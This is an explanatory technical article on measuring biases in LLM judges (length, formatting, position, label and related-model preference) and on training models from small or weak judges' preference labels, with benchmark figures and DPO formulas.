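A judge's accuracy shows how often it errs, but not whether its errors favor one kind of answer. In training, random errors partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a judge that consistently prefers longer answers rewards the student for writing them.

A judge that often picks the longer answer is not necessarily biased, because longer answers are often better. To test for bias, researchers usually change one feature of an answer, keep its quality the same and check whether the verdict changes.

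### Twelve biases in altered answers

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used this method to build JudgeBiasBench, which tests for 12 biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had compared. For seven of the biases, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote both answers, weakening a feature such as length or confident wording in the better answer and adding it to the worse one. The team then dropped every pair for which the choice of a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, no longer matched the human preference. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the original preference still held in 97. Other tests change only the prompt, for instance by swapping the order of the answers or adding a line that most people prefer the worse one.

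Each judge compares the original pair and the altered pair. Its bias sensitivity rate is the share of its correct verdicts that become wrong:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts right on the original pair but wrong on the altered pair}}{\text{verdicts right on the original pair}}$$

The table gives this rate for three of the biases and for all 12 together, followed by the judge's accuracy before and after the alterations. Developers trained the last four models specifically to judge.

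| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position | All 12 | Accuracy, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2% | 42.2% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 71.8% → 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 22.2% | 75.8% → 65.5% |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% | 47.9% | 15.1% | 23.9% | 75.2% → 60.8% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 59.1% | 35.9% | 31.5% | 31.6% | 53.4% → 42.7% |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 15.5% | 38.5% | 65.6% → 44.5% |
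| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 66.1% → 46.1% |

For comparison, the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an overall rate of 10.2%.

Surprisingly, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training a model to judge may teach it to rely on surface features. Prometheus's results are consistent with this. It reversed 68.4% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer sounded more confident and 62.5% when that answer cited authorities, compared with 23.3% and 20.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

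The explanation fits JudgeLM less well. Its accuracy on the original pairs was barely better than guessing, and a judge that guessed at random each time would have a bias sensitivity rate of 50% without any bias. Loss of accuracy is a fairer comparison, because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. JudgeLM lost 10.7 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.4, so they were about equally biased. Prometheus and Auto-J lost about twice as much.

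Training a model to judge doesn't always make it more biased. Selene, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to judge, had a rate of 23.9%, compared with 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although both lost about 14 points of accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on ordinary preference pairs, its rate fell from 26.9% to 20.7%. The poor results of JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus therefore probably come more from their training data and older base models than from judge training itself.

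### Position

The simplest measure of position bias is how often the verdict changes when the answers swap places. On 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 44.4% for Qwen3-4B. This measure also captures randomness, since a judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half the pairs.

A directional score shows whether a judge favours one position. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) counted each verdict for the first position as +1, each verdict for the second as −1 and each tie as 0, then averaged over both orders. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

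All three small judges leaned towards the first slot, with scores of +0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B, +0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and +0.23 for Phi-4-mini. Qwen2.5-7B picked the first slot in both orders on 45.7% of the comparisons and gave the same verdict in both orders on only 31.1%. These figures leave out unreadable replies, and the judges gave readable verdicts in both orders on only 55% to 65% of the comparisons.

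Asking a judge the same question again in the same order does not reveal position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen3-8B almost always repeated its verdict when the order stayed the same, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. But it also had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, with its share of verdicts for one slot 19.2 points away from an even 50%. In JudgeBiasBench, Qwen3-8B chose the better answer in 86.4% of pairs when that answer came first, but reversed 45.8% of those verdicts after a swap, so it was right in both orders on only about 47% of the pairs.

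Larger judges can also show position bias, although the test design affects the result. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) showed five larger or closed judges two identical answers and found a lean towards one position of at most 0.04. However, a judge can easily recognise identical text and call a tie. When Zarei and colleagues used different answers and did not allow ties, their large judges picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of the pairs.

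Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders removes its lean towards one slot, but the average is still less sensitive to quality than an unbiased judge would be. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive this from a model in which an answer's average probability of winning is

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\gamma x + \beta) + \sigma(\gamma x - \beta)\big]$$

Here x is the answer's advantage in quality, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, β is the strength of its position bias, and σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula.

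Suppose an unbiased judge would give the better of two answers a probability of 0.75. Another judge assesses quality equally well, but picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. It gives the better answer a probability of 0.96 when that answer comes first and 0.25 when it comes second. The average is 0.61, which still favors the better answer, but by a much smaller margin than the unbiased judge's 0.75.

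For answers of similar quality, averaging leaves about 1 − D² of the judge's sensitivity, where D is the probability of picking the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of picking the second. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so about 36% of the sensitivity remains. Liu and colleagues found that Gemma-3n-E4B, a small open model from Google, kept 71% of its sensitivity in real data.

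Averaging is still the better choice, but a strongly biased judge will produce many labels so close to 0.5 that a little noise can move them to either side of it.

### Labels

In most pairwise prompts the first answer is also labelled A, so an apparent preference for the first slot may be a preference for the letter. Alignment researchers found a clear case of letter bias in Llama-2-7B-chat during an interpretability project, when they had it classify 10,000 short excerpts from film reviews, half positive and half negative. The prompt offered "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two letters.

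The model classified 100% of the positive reviews correctly but only 15% of the negative ones, apparently because it favored the label B. When the researchers swapped the words "Positive" and "Negative" to check for a preference for positive answers, the model mostly chose "(B) Negative". It still mostly chose B when they listed B first to check for a preference for the last option.

Replacing the letters with P for positive and N for negative raised accuracy to 96% on the negative reviews but lowered it to 75% on the positive ones, so the average rose from 57.5% to 85.5%. Some of this gain may have come from the new letters being the initials of the words they stood for. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may prefer other labels or none.

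When a judge compares two answers in both orders, each answer gets each letter once, so a bias towards one letter evens out. When a grader reads a single answer and chooses between "(A) harmful" and "(B) harmless", the bias evens out only if the researcher swaps the labels. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for a similar bias in numerical scoring by rotating the list of possible scores so that each appears equally often in each position. Its judges include Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

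### Length

Studies of length bias reach very different conclusions. *Reliability without Validity* found almost none. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B. The paper concludes that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, but warns against generalising beyond its single prompt and measure.

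Soumik found large biases in some models by having them compare answers with nearly the same content. To test for length bias, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge (all large or closed) | Length score | Formatting score |
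|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs, so they could recognise when extra length was useful. But the test is small, and Claude's preference for shorter answers amounts to a net difference of six verdicts, which could be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be longer was shorter than the original.

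Soumik's design is better suited to finding a length bias. A correlation on ordinary answers mixes length with quality, because the longer answer may also be more accurate or complete. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that more comparisons of ordinary answers cannot separate the two. Suppose a judge's verdicts depend on θ + cx for each answer, where θ is its quality, x its length and c the judge's length bias. Adding δx to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every verdict as likely as before, so no one can tell from the data how much of the judge's preference for longer answers is bias.

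The correlations in *Reliability without Validity* are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, even two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction. This may be because the judge saw each pair in both orders. If the length difference kept its original sign when the answers swapped places, a real preference for length would cancel out. Whatever the cause, the result is weak evidence that the bias has disappeared.

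Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on small judges. They built answers from true and false statements, so they knew the quality of each one, and added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to some of them. Quality and wording were unrelated by design, which let them estimate the bias towards elaborate wording. The coefficient was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.45 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With two equally good answers and no position bias, these models would choose the more elaborate one about 86% and 81% of the time, respectively. Phi-4 was nearly neutral.

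The effect on rankings was large. When Xu and colleagues ranked 30 answers by Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, on average only half of the five fully correct answers reached the top five. But obvious filler counted against an answer in their tests. The bias seems to favour text that appears to add substance, which may be why results depend so much on how researchers lengthen an answer.

Mikhailov and colleagues instead compared judges with people on ordinary answers. On average, the 12 judges preferred the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the human annotators. On overall quality, the judges' excess preference for length was close to zero when the answers differed in length by less than a quarter, but rose to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long.

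On average, the small judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did. Llama-3.1-8B chose it 1.8 points more often, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini chose it about 2 points less often. These averages hide opposite results across languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was +10.3 points in English and −14.7 in Hindi. Position bias also hides length bias in this measure. A judge that always picks the first slot chooses the longer answer exactly half the time over both orders, so it appears to favour length less than people do. Qwen2.5-7B picked the first slot in both orders on almost half the comparisons.

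The controlled tests show that length bias is still a serious problem in some small judges, including Llama-3.1-8B. The bias varies too much between models for one correction to work for all of them. Researchers can test their own judge by writing the same content at two lengths and comparing the verdicts.

### Formatting

To measure formatting bias, Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and as markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. Each of the 50 pairs appeared in both orders. Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown. The formatting score was larger in magnitude than the length score for every judge except Llama-3.3-70B.

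Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik checked whether people also prefer it. Two people chose markdown 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that readers have no strong shared preference. One of them was Soumik, and a study with more readers could give a different figure. The bias was strongest for factual and technical questions and weakest for creative writing.

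Soumik tested no small judges, but JudgeBiasBench does, using a harder test in which the worse answer has the better formatting. Attractive formatting reversed 22.4% of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts, 42.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 47.9% of Selene's. For Selene and Qwen2.5-7B, it did more harm than added length. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by removing formatting before judging, unless the judge should assess it.

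Soumik also tested several ways to reduce bias. In one, the judge saw the answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Another had it score each answer on five criteria, and a third had it reason step by step before deciding. A combined method used all three. The table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B, the only open-weight judge, agreed with the human labels. LLMBar consists of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

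| Method, with Llama-3.3-70B | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 65.0% | 66.5% |
| Both orders, tie if they conflict | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Scores on five criteria | 67.2% | 58.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.0% | 70.5% |
| All three combined | 69.5% | 53.5% |

The combined method gained 4.5 points on MT-Bench but lost 13 on LLMBar. It also raised the length score from +0.44 to +0.56, so the better agreement on MT-Bench did not come from a weaker length bias. On MT-Bench, the method gained 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

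Ties explain much of this pattern. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Llama-3.3-70B called 4% ties with the plain prompt and 20% with the combined method. The additional ties brought its verdicts closer to the human labels. In every LLMBar pair, one answer is better, so every tie counts as an error. This loss may matter less for training data, because tied pairs that are dropped add no wrong labels.

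Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that improved this judge on both benchmarks. Small judges may respond differently, since some become less accurate when they write out their reasoning.

### Related models

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference narrowly, as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Studies of preference data also need to consider bias towards related models, because a student model may come from the same family as its judge.

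Counting how often a judge picks a related model's answers is not enough, because those answers may be better. Comparing the judge with people helps, but many judges may overrate the same model, for instance because it writes long answers. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore added six control judges, most of them from other families than the models under test. Their score is

$$S = (J - H) - (C - H)$$

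where J is how often the judge prefers the related model's answers, H is how often people do, and C is the average for the control judges. If all of them give valid verdicts on the same pairs, H cancels out and S is simply J − C. The score then shows whether the judge favours the related model more than other judges do, and the human labels no longer affect it.

Averaged over the five criteria, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the answers of the larger Llama-3.3-70B 5.3 percentage points more often than the control judges did (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 8.0). On overall quality, the criterion closest to an ordinary preference label, the difference was 10.0 points. If the control judges preferred Llama-3.3-70B's answers half the time, Llama-3.1-8B would prefer them about 60% of the time, which is enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

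Llama-3.1-8B also favoured the older Llama-3-70B by 5.2 points, but length may explain part of this result. The comparison used only English answers, where Llama-3-70B averaged 320 words and the other models averaged 200 to 246. In English, Llama-3.1-8B favoured longer answers much more than people did. Length is less likely to explain its preference for Llama-3.3-70B, whose answers were not the longest on average in any of the six languages tested.

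The bias varies within a model family. Llama-3.3-70B rated its own answers 3.2 points lower than the control judges did, while the closed GPT-4o-mini favoured its own by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of GPT-4 by 7.0. A simple preference for their own family cannot explain these results, and the judges showed preferences even without being told which model wrote an answer.

Familiar wording is a more plausible cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge can easily predict. A model's own answers often have low perplexity for that model, and answers from models with similar training may too. If this is right, hiding which model wrote an answer will not remove the bias. Using a judge from another model family should help, but only if its training has not led it to favour similar wording.

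## Training a model on preference labels from a small judge

A model can learn from a judge that is often wrong, because random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. A consistent bias changes the direction, and collecting more labels does not correct it.

### Random errors

In DPO, the loss for a pair depends on a margin m, which is β times the difference in g between the two answers. Let m be positive when the student has moved towards the better answer. A correct label gives a loss of −log σ(m), and a flipped label gives −log σ(−m). If the judge flips a share e of its labels at random, the average loss and its slope are

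$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(m) - (1-e)$$

At the start of training the student is identical to the reference model, so m is 0 and σ(m) is 1/2. The slope is then −(1 − 2e)/2, compared with −1/2 for perfect labels, so random errors multiply the average DPO gradient by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.2, the average push towards the better answer is 60% as strong as with perfect labels. The push disappears at e = 0.5, where the labels are no better than chance, and reverses when e is higher.

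Errors also limit how far the student should move. If the judge labels the same pair many times, the loss is lowest where the slope is 0, which happens at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

For e = 0.2 this is log 4, or about 1.39. At that margin σ(m) is 0.8, which is how often the judge picks the better answer. With perfect labels, no finite margin is best.

Judges normally label each pair only once, so their errors have to cancel out across similar pairs. These errors shrink the average gradient but not its variation from pair to pair, so an equally clear signal needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, where e is the judge's error rate. That is 2.8 times as many for e = 0.2 and 25 times for e = 0.4. A student that trains on the same few pairs for too long may also memorise the flipped labels.

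### Why bias does not average out

Suppose the longer answer is the better one in half of all pairs, and a judge gets 20% of its labels wrong. If the errors are random, the judge picks the longer answer half the time, and the student learns no preference about length from the labels. If every error favours the longer answer, the judge is still 80% accurate but picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs. On average, the labels then favour longer answers by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and better answers by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Doubling the number of labels helps the student learn both preferences more reliably.

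The problem also appears in a single pair. If two answers are equally good and the judge picks the longer one 80% of the time, the best-fitting margin is again 1.39, but in favour of the longer answer. The labels look the same as those of a judge that picks the better answer 80% of the time. Similarly, a judge that favours refusals can make a model trained on its labels refuse more often.

Position bias does less damage, because it averages out when the two responses in each pair appear in random order. Training then needs more labels, as it does with random errors, but the model doesn't learn a systematic bias.

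### Smaller labellers

An early test of labeller size fits this account. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of Google's closed PaLM 2 model compare summaries of Reddit posts and checked its labels against confident human preferences.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same slot picked in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

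The smallest labeller was much less accurate than the large one, but the student trained on its labels performed almost as well. All the students started from a PaLM 2 XS model fine-tuned to write summaries. People preferred the student trained on the large model's labels to this starting model 71% of the time, and the student trained on the XS model's labels 68% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and after a correction for length both rates were 59%.

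If the errors were random, the factor 1 − 2e would be 0.56 for the large labeller and 0.25 for the small one (XS). The dataset had about 92,000 comparisons, which may have been enough to make up for the weaker signal. Much of the XS model's error also came from position bias, and the team averaged its probabilities over both orders to counter this. A reward model trained on the XS labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the labels did. The two figures come from different test sets, but we would expect this result if many of the errors cancelled out.

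The small labeller, PaLM 2 XS, produced a better student when it scored the student's answers directly during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between. People preferred this student to the starting model 74% of the time, and to the student trained through a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers and becomes less reliable as the student's answers change.

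### Models that judge their own answers

In one experiment on helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same model as the labeller and the starting student. People preferred the trained student 66% of the time. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated this kind of self-judging over four rounds with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model as a judge on answers that people had ranked. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer 11 times on a five-point scale. The average scores determined the chosen and rejected answers for DPO. The trained model then wrote and scored the answers in the next round.

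In the first two rounds, the model also trained as a judge. It acted as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of its own written judgements and picking the more accurate one, and these choices formed another set of preference pairs.

Earlier self-judging loops had produced longer and longer answers, so the researchers added a rule about length. For example, if the scores for a prompt ran from 3 to 5, the setting used in the final round treated all answers above 4.2 as equally good and made the shortest the chosen answer. It treated all those below 3.8 as equally bad and made the longest the rejected answer.

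On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on the meta-judge.

The judge behind these gains was weak. On 170 pairs of answers by the original model, it agreed with GPT-4 only 56.0% of the time before training and 57.4% after the last round, counting ties as half. But the training pairs were easier to judge, because each contained the best and worst of seven answers by averaged score. On pairs picked that way, it agreed with GPT-4 61.7% of the time after the initial fine-tuning and 64.5% at the end.

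Training the judge on its own verdicts also made it worse in some ways. The meta-judge favoured the judgement that gave the higher score 63.0% of the time before the first round and 97.7% of the time after it. Within two rounds, the average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Position bias also grew, even though the meta-judge saw each pair in both orders, and according to the paper this held back further progress in the third round.

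*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gives another reason such loops stall. The chosen and rejected answers become more alike as the model improves, and because DPO learns from the difference between them, its gradient shrinks towards zero even if every label is correct. The paper proposes taking rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and chosen answers from a temporary version trained one step ahead. Training small models on their own revisions can also cause the text itself to degenerate.

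*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) gives a less optimistic estimate of how much a very small model can improve by training on its own judgments. The study trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DPO on several kinds of scores and tested it on grade-school mathematics. Scores from a strong judge raised accuracy by 7.7 points, and the model's own verdicts raised it by 1.5. Random scores changed it by −0.1 points, close to the zero change that the factor 1 − 2e predicts for coin-flip labels.

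On these problems, the model's scores had a correlation of −0.2 with the strong judge's, so it tended to prefer the answers that the strong judge rated lower. With a different loss that fits the full ranking of the answers rather than only the best and worst, training on the model's own verdicts cut its accuracy from 67.8% to 55.4%. Self-judging also did not improve Qwen3-1.7B, the chat version of the same model, whose accuracy went from 84.3% to 84.1%.

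### A teacher with 125 million parameters

Researchers have since used far smaller labellers by fine-tuning them on human preferences instead of relying on a prompt. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, Meta's 125-million-parameter model. Their main data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

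They split the data in two and kept the human labels for one part only. On that part they fine-tuned OPT-125M on the chosen answers and then trained it with DPO. The result served as the teacher. For every pair in the other part, they calculated how much likelier DPO training had made each answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before DPO}}(y\mid x)}$$

The answer with the higher value became the chosen answer. Finally, a larger student model trained on these labels, first by imitating the chosen answers and then with DPO.

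A separate reward model scored the students' answers, and Tao and Li call the average score the gold reward. OPT-1.3B scored 4.84 when trained on the teacher's labels and 4.63 when trained on human labels. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 7.90 and 7.19. The teacher's labels led to higher scores even though the teacher agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Random errors at that rate would shrink the gradient to about a fifth of its full size.

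Tao and Li tested this by flipping human labels at random until they were equally inaccurate. The student in every row below is OPT-1.3B, which scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning.

| Training labels | Agreement with people | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| Teacher's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human labels with random flips | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Teacher's labels, only where they contradict people | 0% | 4.01 |
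| Human labels from a random 39.4% of pairs, all reversed | 0% | 1.53 |

The teacher's errors did much less harm than random ones, apparently because they fell on pairs of similar quality. The teacher's chosen answers had a gold reward 2.27 points higher on average than the rejected ones where it agreed with people, and only 0.36 points lower where it disagreed. Over the whole dataset, the teacher's labels kept about 80% of the difference in gold reward that the human labels captured, while random flips would have kept about 21%. Brocai and Becker's argument that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking seems to hold for training too.

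The human annotators may also have been wrong about some of these pairs. The reward model agreed with the teacher in 44.3% of the disagreements. In one, a user asked which vegetables have the most health benefits. The human annotator preferred a reply that asked what the user meant, while the teacher and the reward model preferred one that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The annotator could have made a mistake, or the two models could share a bias against clarifying questions.

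There is good evidence that the teacher matched human labels, but only weak evidence that it beat them. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment on five random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 compared five pairs of students on 100 prompts and preferred the teacher's student about half the time in each pair.

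The teacher's size made little difference. OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, trained the same way, produced students about as good as OPT-125M's, and labels from a prompted GPT-4 produced a slightly worse one. Lee and colleagues found that size mattered a lot, but their labellers were only prompted, not fine-tuned. A fine-tuned teacher has learned what the dataset's annotators prefer, and apparently even a tiny model can learn much of that.

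### Weighting labels by confidence

Tao and Li gave every label equal weight when training their student models, even when the teacher model's decision was close. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) give more weight to high-confidence labels. Their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, has three steps.

They begin by replacing the last layer of a small model with one that outputs a single score, and train it on pairs with human labels, usually 30% of the dataset. The loss is the standard one for reward models, so the annotator is in effect a very small reward model. It then scores both answers in each remaining pair, and the higher score marks the chosen answer. Finally, a larger student trains on these pairs, with the loss for each pair multiplied by

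$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(\text{margin}) - 0.5\big)$$

where the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. If the scores are 1.2 and 1.0, the margin is 0.2, σ(0.2) is 0.55 and the weight is about 0.10. A margin of 2 gives σ(2) = 0.88 and a weight of about 0.76, so that pair counts more than seven times as much.

If the annotator is calibrated, σ(margin) is the probability that its label is right, or 1 − e, where e is the probability of error. The formula then gives a weight of 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random errors shrink the gradient, so labels count in proportion to the signal they carry. At the start of training, a weighted label also has the same gradient as a soft label. The two differ later because only the soft label limits how wide the trained model's margin should grow.

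All this depends on C being well calibrated. The paper says it is, but its argument shows only that C lies between 0 and 1. Some of its examples are worrying. In one, a user wanted to get away with not paying taxes, and the annotator preferred the reply "You can download it from your browser" with a confidence of 0.9999, although the human label favored the other reply.

Afzali and colleagues used OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B as annotators, and the students had 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. The datasets were HH-RLHF, the Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and UltraFeedback. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the student's answer after preference training above its answer before. All three kinds of labels covered the same pairs, and the unweighted ones came from Tao and Li's method.

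| Annotator → student | Dataset | Human labels | Unweighted labels | Weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M → OPT-1.3B | HH-RLHF | 71.5% | 66.7% | 69.9% |
| OPT-125M → OPT-13B | HH-RLHF | 56.9% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| OPT-125M → OPT-13B | TL;DR | 57.0% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.1% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-7B | TL;DR | 61.2% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
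| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-14B | HH-RLHF | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-14B | TL;DR | 64.2% | 64.8% | 66.0% |

Averaged over four student sizes, the gain over human labels on HH-RLHF was 4.9 points for the OPT models and 5.8 for the Qwen models. On TL;DR, the gains were 3.0 and 5.3 points. The method also beat training on human labels for the whole dataset, including the 30% used to train the annotator. Its average lead across four test sets was 2.4 points for OPT-1.3B and 5.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, though OPT-1.3B did 2.0 points worse on the combined HH-RLHF data. The paper also reports gains on UltraFeedback, but GPT-4 supplied that dataset's original labels, so those are not gains over human labels.

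### How far to trust these gains

Every score in the table comes from a single training run. The paper's standard deviations measure variation across three parts of the test set, not between training runs. The human-label baseline for OPT-1.3B on HH-RLHF is 71.5% in one experiment and 64.4% in another, and for Qwen2.5-7B it is 71.1% and 61.8%. Whatever the cause, these differences are larger than the average gain.

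The measure may also be rather insensitive to label quality. In Afzali and colleagues' version of Tao and Li's method, OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on HH-RLHF only 52.1% of the time, which is close to chance and well below the 60.6% that Tao and Li reported. Yet the OPT students trained on its labels scored 61.2% on average, compared with 59.9% for those trained on human labels. Either nearly all the teacher's errors were on pairs where they did no harm, or much of the score reflects something other than correct preferences.

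The weak teacher also makes the weighted method look better. The new annotator agreed with people 63.8% of the time, so the last two columns of the table differ in label accuracy as well as weighting. A fairer test of the weighting used the same annotator and changed only the formula. Using σ(margin) itself as the weight, which ranges only from 0.5 to 1, lowered the Qwen student's average from 72.7% to 69.4%. This suggests that the weighting helps, although it is again a single run.

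Each student's score is relative to its own starting point. The starting points differ because each student was first trained to imitate the preferred answers in its own set of labels, and a poor start would make improvement easier. Two other checks reduce this worry, though no people compared the students. When Afzali and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B students directly, the reward model preferred the weighted student to the human-label student on more than half the prompts in all four test sets. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, weighted DPO labels also beat human labels on average, by 3.2 points for OPT-13B and 5.3 for Qwen2.5-14B.

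Afzali and colleagues also combined their weights with robust DPO, a version of the loss that corrects for a known share ε of flipped labels:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here m is the margin in favour of the answer labelled as chosen. If labels are flipped at random and ε is the true flip rate, the average equals the loss with perfect labels. The team set ε to 0.1, although its annotators disagreed with people on more than a third of pairs. Even with the right ε, the correction cannot remove systematic bias, because it assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong.

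Bias in the human labels passes through the annotator to the student. The team deliberately added harmful preferences to the annotator's training data. When the share of these preferences rose from 5% to 20%, the weighted student's score on harmless answers fell from 69.3% to 65.1%, and the unweighted student's fell from 70.1% to 62.2%. Weighting reduced the drop, but an annotator trained on biased data can still give wrong labels with high confidence.

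These results don't show that a prompted chat model would do as well, because the annotators in both studies were scorers fine-tuned on tens of thousands of human labels from the same dataset they later labeled. They also appear to work only on answers similar to those they were trained on. When Afzali and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B judge new answers that the student wrote during training, the student scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 85.3% when an existing reward model judged them. On TL;DR it scored 46.2%, so the student ended up worse than it began. That reward model also had 0.5 billion parameters, which suggests the problem was the annotator's training data, not its size.

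In Lee and colleagues' direct-scoring experiment, a small prompted model, PaLM 2 XS, successfully judged new answers. Its knowledge of quality did not come from one fixed set of pairs. But PaLM 2 XS is closed, and there is no comparable experiment with the small open models tested here.

### Keeping only the verdicts that survive a swap

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, wanted to make short Chinese essays by Qwen3-0.6B sound less like machine writing. The model wrote eight essays for each of 32 prompts, and a prompted judge compared 382 pairs in both orders. Qian kept the 307 pairs in which the judge preferred the same essay both times, using 240 for training and holding out the other 67, which came from eight separate prompts.

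The best result came from a first run on 89 pairs, which took 4.5 minutes on a graphics card. In 24 comparisons on the held-out prompts, the trained student beat the original model 18 times, lost twice and tied four times. Its win rate was 0.833, with ties counted as half a win (95% confidence interval 0.708 to 0.938). The student also stopped repeating itself, which had been the most common fault in the judge's comments.

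Qian's student was small, but the judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active at a time, according to its developer's documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. The same model labelled the training pairs and judged the final comparisons, so the win rate shows that the student learned this judge's preferences. Qian acknowledges that the judge's agreement with people remains unconfirmed, and eight prompts are very few.

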